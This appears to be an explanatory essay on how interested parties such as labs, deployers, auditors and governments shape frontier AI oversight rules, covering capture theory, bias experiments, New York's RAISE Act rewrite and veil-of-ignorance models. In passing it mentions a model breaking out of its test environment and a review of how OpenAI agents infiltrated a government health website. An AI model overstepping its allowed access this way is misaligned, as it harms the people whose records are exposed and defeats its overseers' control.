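# How interested parties can write impartial rules for frontier AI oversight

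## The bodies that write rules for frontier AI and the stakes of their members

Frontier AI oversight is the body of laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments that govern the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers or labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Any obligations they have may include testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, letting outsiders inspect their work and, in some proposals, keeping the means to switch a model off. Legislators write some of these rules, companies write others, and many come from mixed groups of officials, company staff and outside experts. A rule-writing body is any public, private or mixed group that drafts binding or voluntary rules for frontier developers.

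Drafting such rules takes knowledge that few people outside the labs have. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that most of the researchers able to evaluate a frontier system work for the labs. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and the academics who remain often need a company's computers for their experiments. Even METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, depends on the labs for early access and receives computing credits from them. Hatheway uses these facts to argue for independent research institutes, but the dependence they show is hard to dispute.

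A November 2026 proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shows the difficulty. He called on all developers to accept common limits on how powerful their models may become until researchers can better understand and monitor them. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and he left the first limit open (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Few people are better placed to judge whether perplexity is a sensible measure, but he works for a company that the limit would either slow down or protect, depending on where it fell relative to OpenAI's models and those of its rivals.

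### Interest, impartiality and capture

Pachocki would be an interested drafter of such a limit, meaning a person or organisation that helps write a rule and stands to gain or lose by its content. The term does not imply bad faith, and some drafters have stronger interests than others. A lab's lawyer has a direct stake, while an academic whose next experiment depends on a lab's computers has a weaker one.

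A rule is impartial if its drafters could justify it to everyone it affects without appealing to any one party's advantage. Such a rule can still treat parties differently. A testing duty that applies to five companies and exempts five thousand others can be impartial if only those five build models that pose the danger. Capture means steering rules, or their enforcement, towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. Drafters with a stake in the rules make capture possible but not certain.

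An impartial procedure does not guarantee an impartial rule, and is not always needed to produce one. Suppose three labs, meeting alone, agree that every developer must tell the government and its own customers within three days when a model breaks out of its test environment. No outsider had a say, yet the labs could defend the rule to rivals, customers and the public. Now suppose a hundred citizens, chosen by lottery and owning no shares in AI, write the reporting rule instead. They hear briefings only from large companies and require every developer to staff a reporting office day and night, which drives small developers out of business. Outsiders often cannot easily judge a rule on its merits, so they have to rely on who wrote it and how, which makes the procedure matter more.

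Interested parties can also capture the enforcement of a rule, not just its writing. In the autumn of 2026 the White House and leading AI companies issued a voluntary accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the company under audit hires the auditor, enforcement could be captured even if the rules are well written. Australia plans instead to have a new regulator enforce mandatory duties with significant penalties, and labs would have to let independent evaluators examine their models,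 according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

### Who drafts, who pays and what binds

In the United States, current federal measures are largely voluntary, and binding law comes from the states. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, points to California's transparency act, in force since January 2026, under which large developers must make their safety frameworks public and report the most serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

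Congress has introduced bills on frontier AI but has not enacted any. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has since been reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A Senate proposal described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write the technical detail instead of members of Congress.

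Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a private standards authority without government oversight by early 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The British government wants world leaders to ratify an AI agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press article *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

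| Body | Who drafts | Who pays | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (a unit of the European Commission) and its Code of Practice | Independent chairs, with input from labs, academics and civil society | The EU budget | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act behind the Code is law |
| US Congress | Members and their staff, perhaps with NIST for the detail | Federal taxpayers | Yes once enacted; no frontier bill had become law by late November 2026 |
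| US states | State legislators | State taxpayers | Yes, in the four states that Tam lists, from differing dates |
| White House accord | The White House and the signatory companies issued it jointly | The companies, for their own controls and auditors | No |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The three founding labs | The industry, if the authority follows its model, the US brokers' regulator FINRA | Unclear; Stan reports no agreed enforcement powers |
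| Standards committees (ISO worldwide, CEN-CENELEC in Europe) | Experts from companies, universities and public bodies | Largely the experts' employers | Not alone; a law or contract can give a standard force |
| Intergovernmental bodies (G20, United Nations) | Government delegations | Member states | Only if states adopt a binding treaty |

### What each party stands to gain

The leading labs have enormous sums at stake. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that Anthropic, which investors had valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, was preparing a public share offering that autumn. A strict rule can delay or stop a product, so such a company has an obvious interest in light regulation. Yet the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all asked for regulation, which can also benefit their companies. Complying with one national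 law costs less than complying with fifty state laws, and a Just Security roundup of comments on the US AI Action Plan reports that both Google and OpenAI asked for a federal law to displace conflicting state rules. A settled procedure would also spare the labs surprises like those of summer 2026, when Washington twice intervened to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which recounts those interventions, adds that the big labs have a competitive motive, because they already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process would require, and start-ups do not.

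The labs disagree over who should oversee frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, modelled on the aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum under US leadership. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the joint standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Rivals writing rules together will catch some of each other's self-serving clauses, but they have less reason to object to a clause that favours them all, such as one that removes stricter state laws.

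For smaller developers, the threshold at which a rule begins to apply can matter more than the duties it imposes. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups and academic systems but cover every frontier-class model, open or closed. One House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. A drafter from a closed lab would lose nothing by this clause, but even well-funded open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run it, would struggle to comply because nobody can recall copies that already run on other people's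 machines.

Larger companies also use the small firms' argument. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA warned at a panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most. He may well be right, but CCIA's estimate that displacing state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is weaker evidence, because it depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

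Firms that deploy AI without building it have begun to organise too. On 19 November 2026 FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council with an open letter complaining that the policy debate had so far left out corporate America. Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, reports two concerns from John Bailey, an adviser to the council. The first is that labs must report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses must contain the damage. The second is that a "kill switch", with which a lab or an official could abruptly shut down a faulty model, creates a new danger for companies that have built the model into critical systems.

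Bailey's complaint about incident reports suggests a rule that would probably pass the test of impartiality, since an airline's passengers gain as much as the airline when it learns of a defect. The shutdown question is harder because a deployer bears much of the loss from an outage, while the harm from a dangerous model left running may fall on people who never bought anything from the deployer. Deployers would probably favour slower shutdowns than the public would choose, though the public also suffers when a bank or an airline stops working.

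At least some of the seven companies had been involved before. NIST (2024) lists Pfizer alongside OpenAI and Meta as members of its AI safety consortium, which advises the agency, and what appears to be another edition of the list includes Deere & Company and GE Aerospace Research. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has been recruiting for a separate cross-sector group that would pass its views on AI guardrails to the Trump administration, according to FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’*. Axios (2025) reported that eight technology firms, including Salesforce and Docusign, had formed a similar lobby, the AI Integrators Council, in June 2025. Still, membership in a consortium as large as NIST's gives a company little influence over any text, and none of the seven signed the accord.

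Auditors gain from rules that make audits compulsory, and they gain more when audits are required more often and of more companies. PwC, Deloitte and Ernst & Young all appear on the NIST lists. An audit firm also has reason to prefer checks that its existing staff can carry out, and to stay on good terms with the labs that hire it. Insurers' interests are easier to infer than to document. Several bills before Congress would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies that build or operate those agents, which would give the companies a reason to buy insurance. To price that insurance, an insurer needs incident data and a clear standard of care, so it would gain from rules that supply both. It would also gain from a standard narrow enough to keep claims down.

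Governments also have stakes. A government that hosts leading labs can expect tax revenue, military advantage and early access to new models, and it may protect those labs from regulation by its own states or provinces. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. The bill then failed in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

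A government without a leading lab bears more of the risk and gets less of the revenue. Australia announced its mandatory rules on the day it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents had infiltrated a government health website. Such a government will tend to want prompt notice of incidents and access for its own evaluators, and it loses little if development slows. That inclines it towards strictness but doesn't make it impartial, because people elsewhere bear some of the harm from delay. Many governments have a stake in both safety and the growth of their own AI industry. Canada's new advisory council is to advise on both making AI safer and fostering "national champions", according to AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*.

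### People without a seat

The same Canadian council includes a venture capitalist, an adviser to the consulting firm McKinsey and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Trade unions sit on a separate council, whose first meeting dealt with skills training, worker rights and workforce transitions, so workers have much less say in how safe AI systems must be than in how AI affects their jobs.

Members of the wider public mostly have no seat on these bodies and can only vote in elections. In one exit poll after the US midterms, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but a vote for a candidate gives little guidance on where to set a testing threshold. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, argues that the public has little or no oversight of the character of the models its government adopts. He proposes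 that 100 randomly selected citizens choose among competing sets of principles for those models. Some advocacy groups do take part, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI, which are on NIST's 2024 list along with many companies.

Some countries have neither an AI lab nor a market large enough to give them bargaining power. Their residents have no vote in the legislatures that matter most, and at best a distant delegate represents them in intergovernmental talks. The people whose records were on the Australian health website did not help write the rules under which OpenAI tested its agents. Future generations, who would bear the longest-lasting consequences of a serious failure, cannot take part.

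## How a drafter's interest gets into the text

A drafter can usually favour one company without naming it. Rules consist largely of numbers, definitions and exceptions that look neutral, but each costs some companies more than others. A leading lab can gain from a rule that lowers its own costs, or from one that its rivals can less easily afford, such as a complex certification requirement.

### How a threshold divides companies

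A rule might require every developer above a certain revenue to buy an independent audit for $5 million a year (all figures here are invented). A firm with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.0125 per cent of it on the audit, while a firm with $600 million would spend 0.83 per cent, a share about 67 times as large.

Both firms pay for an audit if the threshold is $500 million, but raising it to $1 billion saves the smaller firm $5 million and the larger one nothing. The larger firm therefore has a reason to argue for $500 million and the smaller firm for $1 billion. Both can make a respectable public case. The larger firm can argue that a model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it, and the smaller firm can argue that an audit bill should not decide which companies survive.

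A third firm might have raised $3 billion from investors and spend $1 billion a year on computing, yet sell almost nothing. Both revenue thresholds would leave it out, even if its model were the most capable of the three. A threshold set in computing costs would catch it, so the choice of unit can matter more than the number. Companies can also plan around a fixed number once they know it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI, notes that banks did this. He prefers thresholds that move with the industry's progress because labs would find it harder to time their releases around them.

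### Other places where a rule can tilt

The preferences in this table are inferences from each company's costs and competitive position, and a particular company may want something different.

| Part of the text | A leading lab would probably want | A smaller rival would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | One low enough to include its rivals | A high one, in a unit on which it scores low |
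| Definitions, such as "incident" | Confirmed harm only, so that near misses stay private | A short, closed list that it can apply without a legal team |
| Test design | Tests that its own staff already run | Cheap standard tests, ideally at public expense |
| Deadlines | Long reporting deadlines, but an early start for duties it already meets | Long reporting deadlines and a late start |
| Exemptions | Models that it uses only inside the company | Start-ups, research projects and open-weight models |
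| Discretionary words, such as "reasonable" | Flexible wording that its lawyers can argue over | A checklist that guarantees compliance |
| Penalties | A fixed maximum in dollars | A percentage of revenue |
| Clauses that displace other laws | One national law in place of stricter state laws | The same, if the national law keeps exemptions for small firms |

Technical experts can most easily write their interests into a rule through test design, because few outsiders can tell what a test leaves out. Mehta's own proposal would count the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by each tester's access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as one hour, and an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2. So 1,000 hours through the public interface count as only 200, before a further adjustment for the testers' independence. Mehta calls the weights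 placeholders, but a rule that required 1,000 unweighted hours would let a lab comply without showing its model's internals to anyone.

Discretionary words such as "reasonable" are harder to judge. If a regulator decides what is reasonable by looking at what the industry ordinarily does, the leading labs' existing practice becomes the standard. But the word also lets a regulator demand more as safety methods improve, which a fixed checklist would not, so its presence alone is poor evidence of bias.

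A low penalty can undo the rest of a rule. In the invented example, if the maximum fine for skipping the audit is $1 million, a firm that cares only about money will pay the fine and save $4 million. A $10 million fine would make the audit cheaper for both firms, though it would cost the smaller one 1.7 per cent of its revenue and the larger one 0.025 per cent. A clause that displaces other laws can do even more damage. If a national law with modest duties cancels stronger state laws, it may leave the public with less protection than before.

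### Why good faith is not enough

Drafters can write a rule that favours them without meaning to. People tend to judge what is fair or likely in ways that suit their own interests, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this bias in experiments based on one lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. The researchers randomly made each participant the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both sides the same case materials. They then asked each participant to guess what a judge had awarded and to say what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. The judge had awarded $30,560.

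In an early version with 160 students, plaintiffs guessed $38,953 on average and defendants guessed $24,426. Plaintiffs also put the fair settlement about $17,700 higher than defendants did, although everyone had read the same facts and sides were assigned at random.

The team then varied when participants learned their role. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that one group learned it before reading the case, while the other learned it only after reading the case, guessing the award and judging what was fair. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased judgment they had already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did reach agreement less often.

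That result now looks weaker. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares the credibility of rival explanations given the data, favoured a model with no effect. They still judged the replication a success, partly because they could trace how the bias worked: participants who knew their role gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side, and this accounted for the lost settlements. A lab's delegate to a rule-writing body likewise always knows who their employer is before reading the arguments.

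Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that participants told of the bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. If that holds for drafters, requiring them to disclose their interests will inform readers but will not make the drafters more objective.

The same study found a remedy that worked much better. The researchers had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the lawsuit, with legal fees of $5,000 a side for every five minutes without a deal. In 23 of the pairs, both students first wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

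A rule-writing body could easily copy this by asking each drafter to write down the best objections to any clause they propose, but later evidence suggests that it should not expect too much. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tried the exercise in a study of 468 students from twelve US law schools. It reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the judge's award but not in their views of what was fair, and drafting a rule depends heavily on views about fairness. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study in which the exercise did not work for practising lawyers with real cases, possibly because they had more invested in the outcome.

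Professional training doesn't remove the bias that comes from having an interest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five deliberately ambiguous cases. Auditors who imagined that the company under audit had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference was modest, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the clients were imaginary, and a real one would presumably have more influence. In follow-up experiments with members of the public, the researchers paid participants for accurate private estimates, yet the estimates still favoured the side each participant had represented. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their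 own biased figures.

None of these experiments involved writing a rule. The experimental lawsuit had two sides arguing over one sum of money for half an hour, while drafters of AI rules argue for months with many parties, who may correct some of one another's errors. But the experiments suggest that a drafter's sincerity is a poor test of a clause, since a lab's engineer may honestly believe that the safest threshold is the one that suits the lab.

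### Capture theory and its problem of proof

Economists have long studied how companies deliberately shape rules in their own favor. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Governments can subsidize companies and keep new competitors out of a market, so companies have reason to seek regulation as well as to resist it.

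The theory rests on companies having a stronger incentive to lobby than consumers do. Suppose a clause is worth $50 million to each of four companies and costs each of 200 million consumers one dollar. The total gain equals the total loss, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists, while few consumers would spend an afternoon opposing the clause to save a dollar.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says AI is prone to capture partly because of rapid innovation and the labs' hold on expertise and computing power. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI also threatens the economic interests of lawyers, health care providers, media companies and other established groups. These groups would have their own reasons to press for rules that slow AI down, so a rule that the labs dislike is not necessarily impartial.

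Stigler's idea can be applied so loosely that no outcome would count against it. A critic can call a strict rule capture because it keeps out small firms, or a lax rule capture because it spares large ones. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss address this problem in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited. They would require anyone who alleges capture to set out a view of the public interest that others can contest, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic would also have to show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, since a partly captured rule may still do more good than no rule.

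Early research on AI policy did not try to meet that standard. Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over the information that reaches officials. The experts worried most about weak or missing regulation. Their answers help researchers decide where to look for influence, but an expert's suspicion cannot show that a company changed a particular clause. To show that, researchers need at least two versions of the same text.

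### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act offers such a comparison. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a New York governor can still negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, through chapter amendments.

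Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose a complete rewrite. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that her text copied almost word for word California's transparency act, which California had changed significantly at the request of AI developers. She signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

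| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Who asked for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The governor proposed California's text; the sponsors wanted the computing test |
| Dangerous models | No release if the model poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban; developers only have to give a warning in their safety plans | The governor's text had no ban; the sponsors wanted one |
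| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for imminent threats | Within 72 hours, including when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | The governor proposed 15 days and definite incidents only; the sponsors won back most of their version |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | The governor, as part of her amendments |
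| Oversight office | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Agreed in the negotiations; Gounardes counted it as a gain |

City & State New York covers most of these changes. The computing threshold and the wording of the ban come from the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms the new revenue test. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* gives the original fines, and *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* gives the reduced ones.

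The sponsors also bargained over single words. They secured wording that requires developers to explain how they will "handle" risks rather than "approach" them, and to describe their safety measures in "detail". An official can more easily fault a company for failing to handle a risk than for failing to approach it.

The amendments benefited different developers in different ways. The largest labs fall under the law by either threshold, so the switch from computing power to revenue did not help them, and it freed potential rivals from the heaviest duties. It helped firms with ample investment and few sales, like the one in the third part of the invented example. City & State New York adds that the computing test would have reached developers in China and elsewhere that tend to earn less. The largest labs gained from the lower fines and the removal of the ban. Gounardes complained of "tech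 and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws", and the threshold change fits the interests of venture capital better than those of the leading labs.

Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from technology companies, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The two texts show exactly where several duties became lighter. Together with the reporting, they also establish that the governor worked from California's wording, but not why she chose it or whether the industry caused the changes.

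Hochul may have had other reasons. Morrison Foerster mentions simpler compliance for companies that operate in both states as a likely benefit of matching California's law. President Trump had also just issued an order aimed at limiting state AI laws, and she may have thought a shared standard would be easier to defend. The sponsors had reason to present the result as a victory over the industry.

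New York's case is suggestive but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The duties clearly became lighter, and one can argue that the public lost by this, because a developer with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. One can also argue that the public gains when states agree on one rule. The evidence is weakest on causation. Dated letters, meeting records or marked-up drafts could show that a company proposed a phrase before the governor adopted it, but she might still have adopted it because she found the argument for it convincing.

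An unchanged text proves even less, because a company that helped write the first draft has no need to amend it later. Comparing versions, including the published drafts of the EU Code, would not reveal that company's influence. Influence can also spread when one jurisdiction borrows another's wording. Any concession that developers won in California could have reached New York through Hochul's proposal without further meetings in Albany.

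## Choosing rules before it is known whom they will favour

Outsiders can rarely prove that a company steered a particular clause, so it would help to remove the temptation beforehand. One way is to have drafters settle a rule before they can tell whether it will help or hurt them. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) gives everyday examples. Teachers mark papers without seeing the names, and orchestras hear applicants play behind a screen. An official who regulates the stock market can put her investments in a blind trust, which a trustee manages without telling her what it holds. Even if she is selfish, she can't favour her own shares without knowing which ones she owns.

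### The veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, health, race or sex. They would look after their own interests but could not tailor the principles to suit themselves. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, but he and Rawls derived different principles from it.

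Harsanyi assumed people behind the veil would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone, and would therefore choose the principles with the highest average welfare. Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would not gamble with a choice that governed their whole lives. He argued they would use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

Suppose one arrangement gives three people 12, 10 and 2 units of welfare, and another gives them 7, 6 and 5. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the first because the average is 8 instead of 6. Rawls's reasoning favours the second because the worst-off person gets 5 instead of 2. His "difference principle" allows economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes this phrase along with his guarantees of equal liberty and fair opportunity.

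Harsanyi objected that maximin is far too cautious. If the first arrangement gave the three people 1,000, 1,000 and 4.9, maximin would still require the second, giving up an enormous gain for two people to spare the third a trivial loss. Rawls answered that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, where he did not expect such extreme choices to arise. Scholars disagree about whether private companies belong to those institutions, so it is unclear how far his principle applies to AI labs.

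Two impartial people could therefore disagree about how strict AI oversight should be. A release rule might make most people slightly richer but expose a few to a serious cyberattack. Harsanyi would accept it if the total gains were large enough, while a follower of Rawls would want to know what happens to the few. Bet On It's *The Veil of Implausibility* argues that the veil of ignorance is not a plausible test of moral rules at all. Vermeule avoids much of this dispute because he wants real institutions to prevent only the crudest self-dealing, which every serious account of impartiality would condemn.

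### The veil of uncertainty

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people who draft real rules may still be unsure how a rule will affect them, even though they know who they are. Card players can agree on fair rules before the deal because nobody knows who will get the good cards. Likewise, people choosing a constitution's voting rules can't foresee whether they will be in the majority or the minority on each later question.

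Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan developed this idea of a veil of uncertainty in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued that the more general a rule is and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for people to predict how it will affect their own interests. Vermeule explains that a drafter behind Rawls's veil knows that a rule will favour A over B but not which of them she will be, whereas a drafter behind the veil of uncertainty knows that she is A but not whether the rule will favour A or B.

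A simple model shows how this could change a lab's choice. Suppose two labs must agree on a testing rule. Under rule L, whichever lab has the most capable model when the rule takes effect designs the tests that both must pass. The leader gains 10 and the follower gains 2. Under rule G, an independent body designs the tests, and the leader gains 7 and the follower 6. (All the numbers are invented.)

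A lab that expects to lead with probability p can expect 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p from rule L and 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p from rule G. It prefers L only if 2 + 8p > 6 + p, so p must be above 4/7, or about 0.57.

If the rule takes effect tomorrow, today's leading lab might put its chance of leading at 0.9. It would expect 9.2 from L and 6.9 from G, so it would argue for L. If the rule takes effect in a year, the same lab might put its chance at only 0.55. It would expect 6.4 from L and 6.55 from G, so it would switch to G while being just as selfish. Its rival, with a 0.45 chance of leading, would also prefer G.

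The result depends on the payoffs. If L replaces G, the leader gains 3 and the follower loses 4, and the threshold of 4/7 is the follower's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the leader's gain. If L gave the leader 19 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 1/4, and two evenly matched labs would both choose L. So uncertainty leads labs to the rule with the highest expected payoff for labs, which isn't necessarily an equal rule. Harsanyi's reasoning would do much the same if only the labs counted.

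The labs might also consider rule Z, under which there is no oversight. The leader gains 9 and the follower 8, but people outside the labs lose 20. In the table, for simplicity, outsiders neither gain nor lose under L or G.

| Rule | Leader gains | Follower gains | Outsiders gain | Expected by a lab with p = 0.9 | Expected by a lab with p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: the leader designs the tests | 10 | 2 | 0 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
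| G: an independent body designs them | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.55 |
| Z: no oversight | 9 | 8 | −20 | 8.9 | 8.55 |

Both labs prefer Z to G by 2 at every value of p. Only a lab with a chance of leading above 6/7 (about 0.86) prefers L to Z, because L holds back its rival. When delay lowers the leader's chance from 0.9 to 0.55, the leader switches from L to Z rather than to G. The follower also prefers Z, and outsiders lose 20. Uncertainty has ended the labs' disagreement, but it has also removed the leader's only reason to want a rule.

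A full veil of ignorance would have prevented this. Someone with an equal chance of being the leader, the follower or the outsiders, counted here as one party, would expect 4 on average from L, 4.33 from G and −1 from Z. Someone using maximin would also reject Z, because of the outsiders' loss. The veil of uncertainty fails to protect outsiders because a lab never expects to become one. A lab's staff are also members of the public and would share in a disaster, which might make them more careful than in the model. But the company would still bear only part of the loss. Someone outside the labs would therefore have to rule out Z before uncertainty could help with the choice between L and G.

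### How uncertain the labs are

A leading lab has good reason to doubt that it will stay in first place. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one capability score per model. Lee (2026), who works there, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023 and that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

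Some of those changes happened when a lab overtook its own model. Globaia, an online dashboard that uses Epoch's data, shows the record passing from one lab to another only 12 times since GPT-4. If the two counts are comparable, at least five of the 17 changes took place within a single lab. But leads are narrow. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point, and ProPakistani reports that Anthropic had gone more than a year without the lead before that.

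On this evidence, a leading lab with several close rivals could easily put its chance of still leading a year later below 4/7. It may be more certain of its estimate than an outsider would be, though, because its staff know how its unreleased models perform.

It is much easier to predict which developers will be in the leading group than how they will rank within it. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. A drafter from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't know whose model will be best next spring, but can be fairly sure that their employer will still be a large American developer with a costly model and a legal department.

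The three labs' uncertainty about whom a rule will favour therefore varies from clause to clause. They might write an even-handed rule on which of their models an evaluator should test first, because any of them could be ahead when the tests begin. They have no comparable uncertainty about a certification process that start-ups can't afford, or about a national law that displaces stricter state laws, because each lab benefits from these whether or not it is ahead. As founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, they would be unsure which of them some of its rules will favour, but would have little doubt about which rules favour all three over everyone else.

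### Ways to create uncertainty, and their costs

Vermeule studied legal devices that leave decision-makers unsure who will benefit. One is generality, meaning that a rule covers a type of conduct and doesn't single anyone out. As a counterexample, he invents a law that imposes the death penalty on "anyone named Vermeule" who steals. Legislators who passed it would know exactly whom it could hurt. He adds that a general law must also apply only to future conduct, because legislators could safely impose a harsh penalty on everyone who had stolen in the past if they and their friends had not.

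A rule-writing body could follow this advice by covering all future models above some level of capability instead of naming a model already on sale. But when only a few companies fit the general wording, it does little to hide whom the rule will affect. Each of the largest labs already knows that its revenue exceeds New York's $500 million threshold. General rules are also less precise, and a duty broad enough to cover chatbots, coding agents and whatever the labs build next year may suit none of them well.

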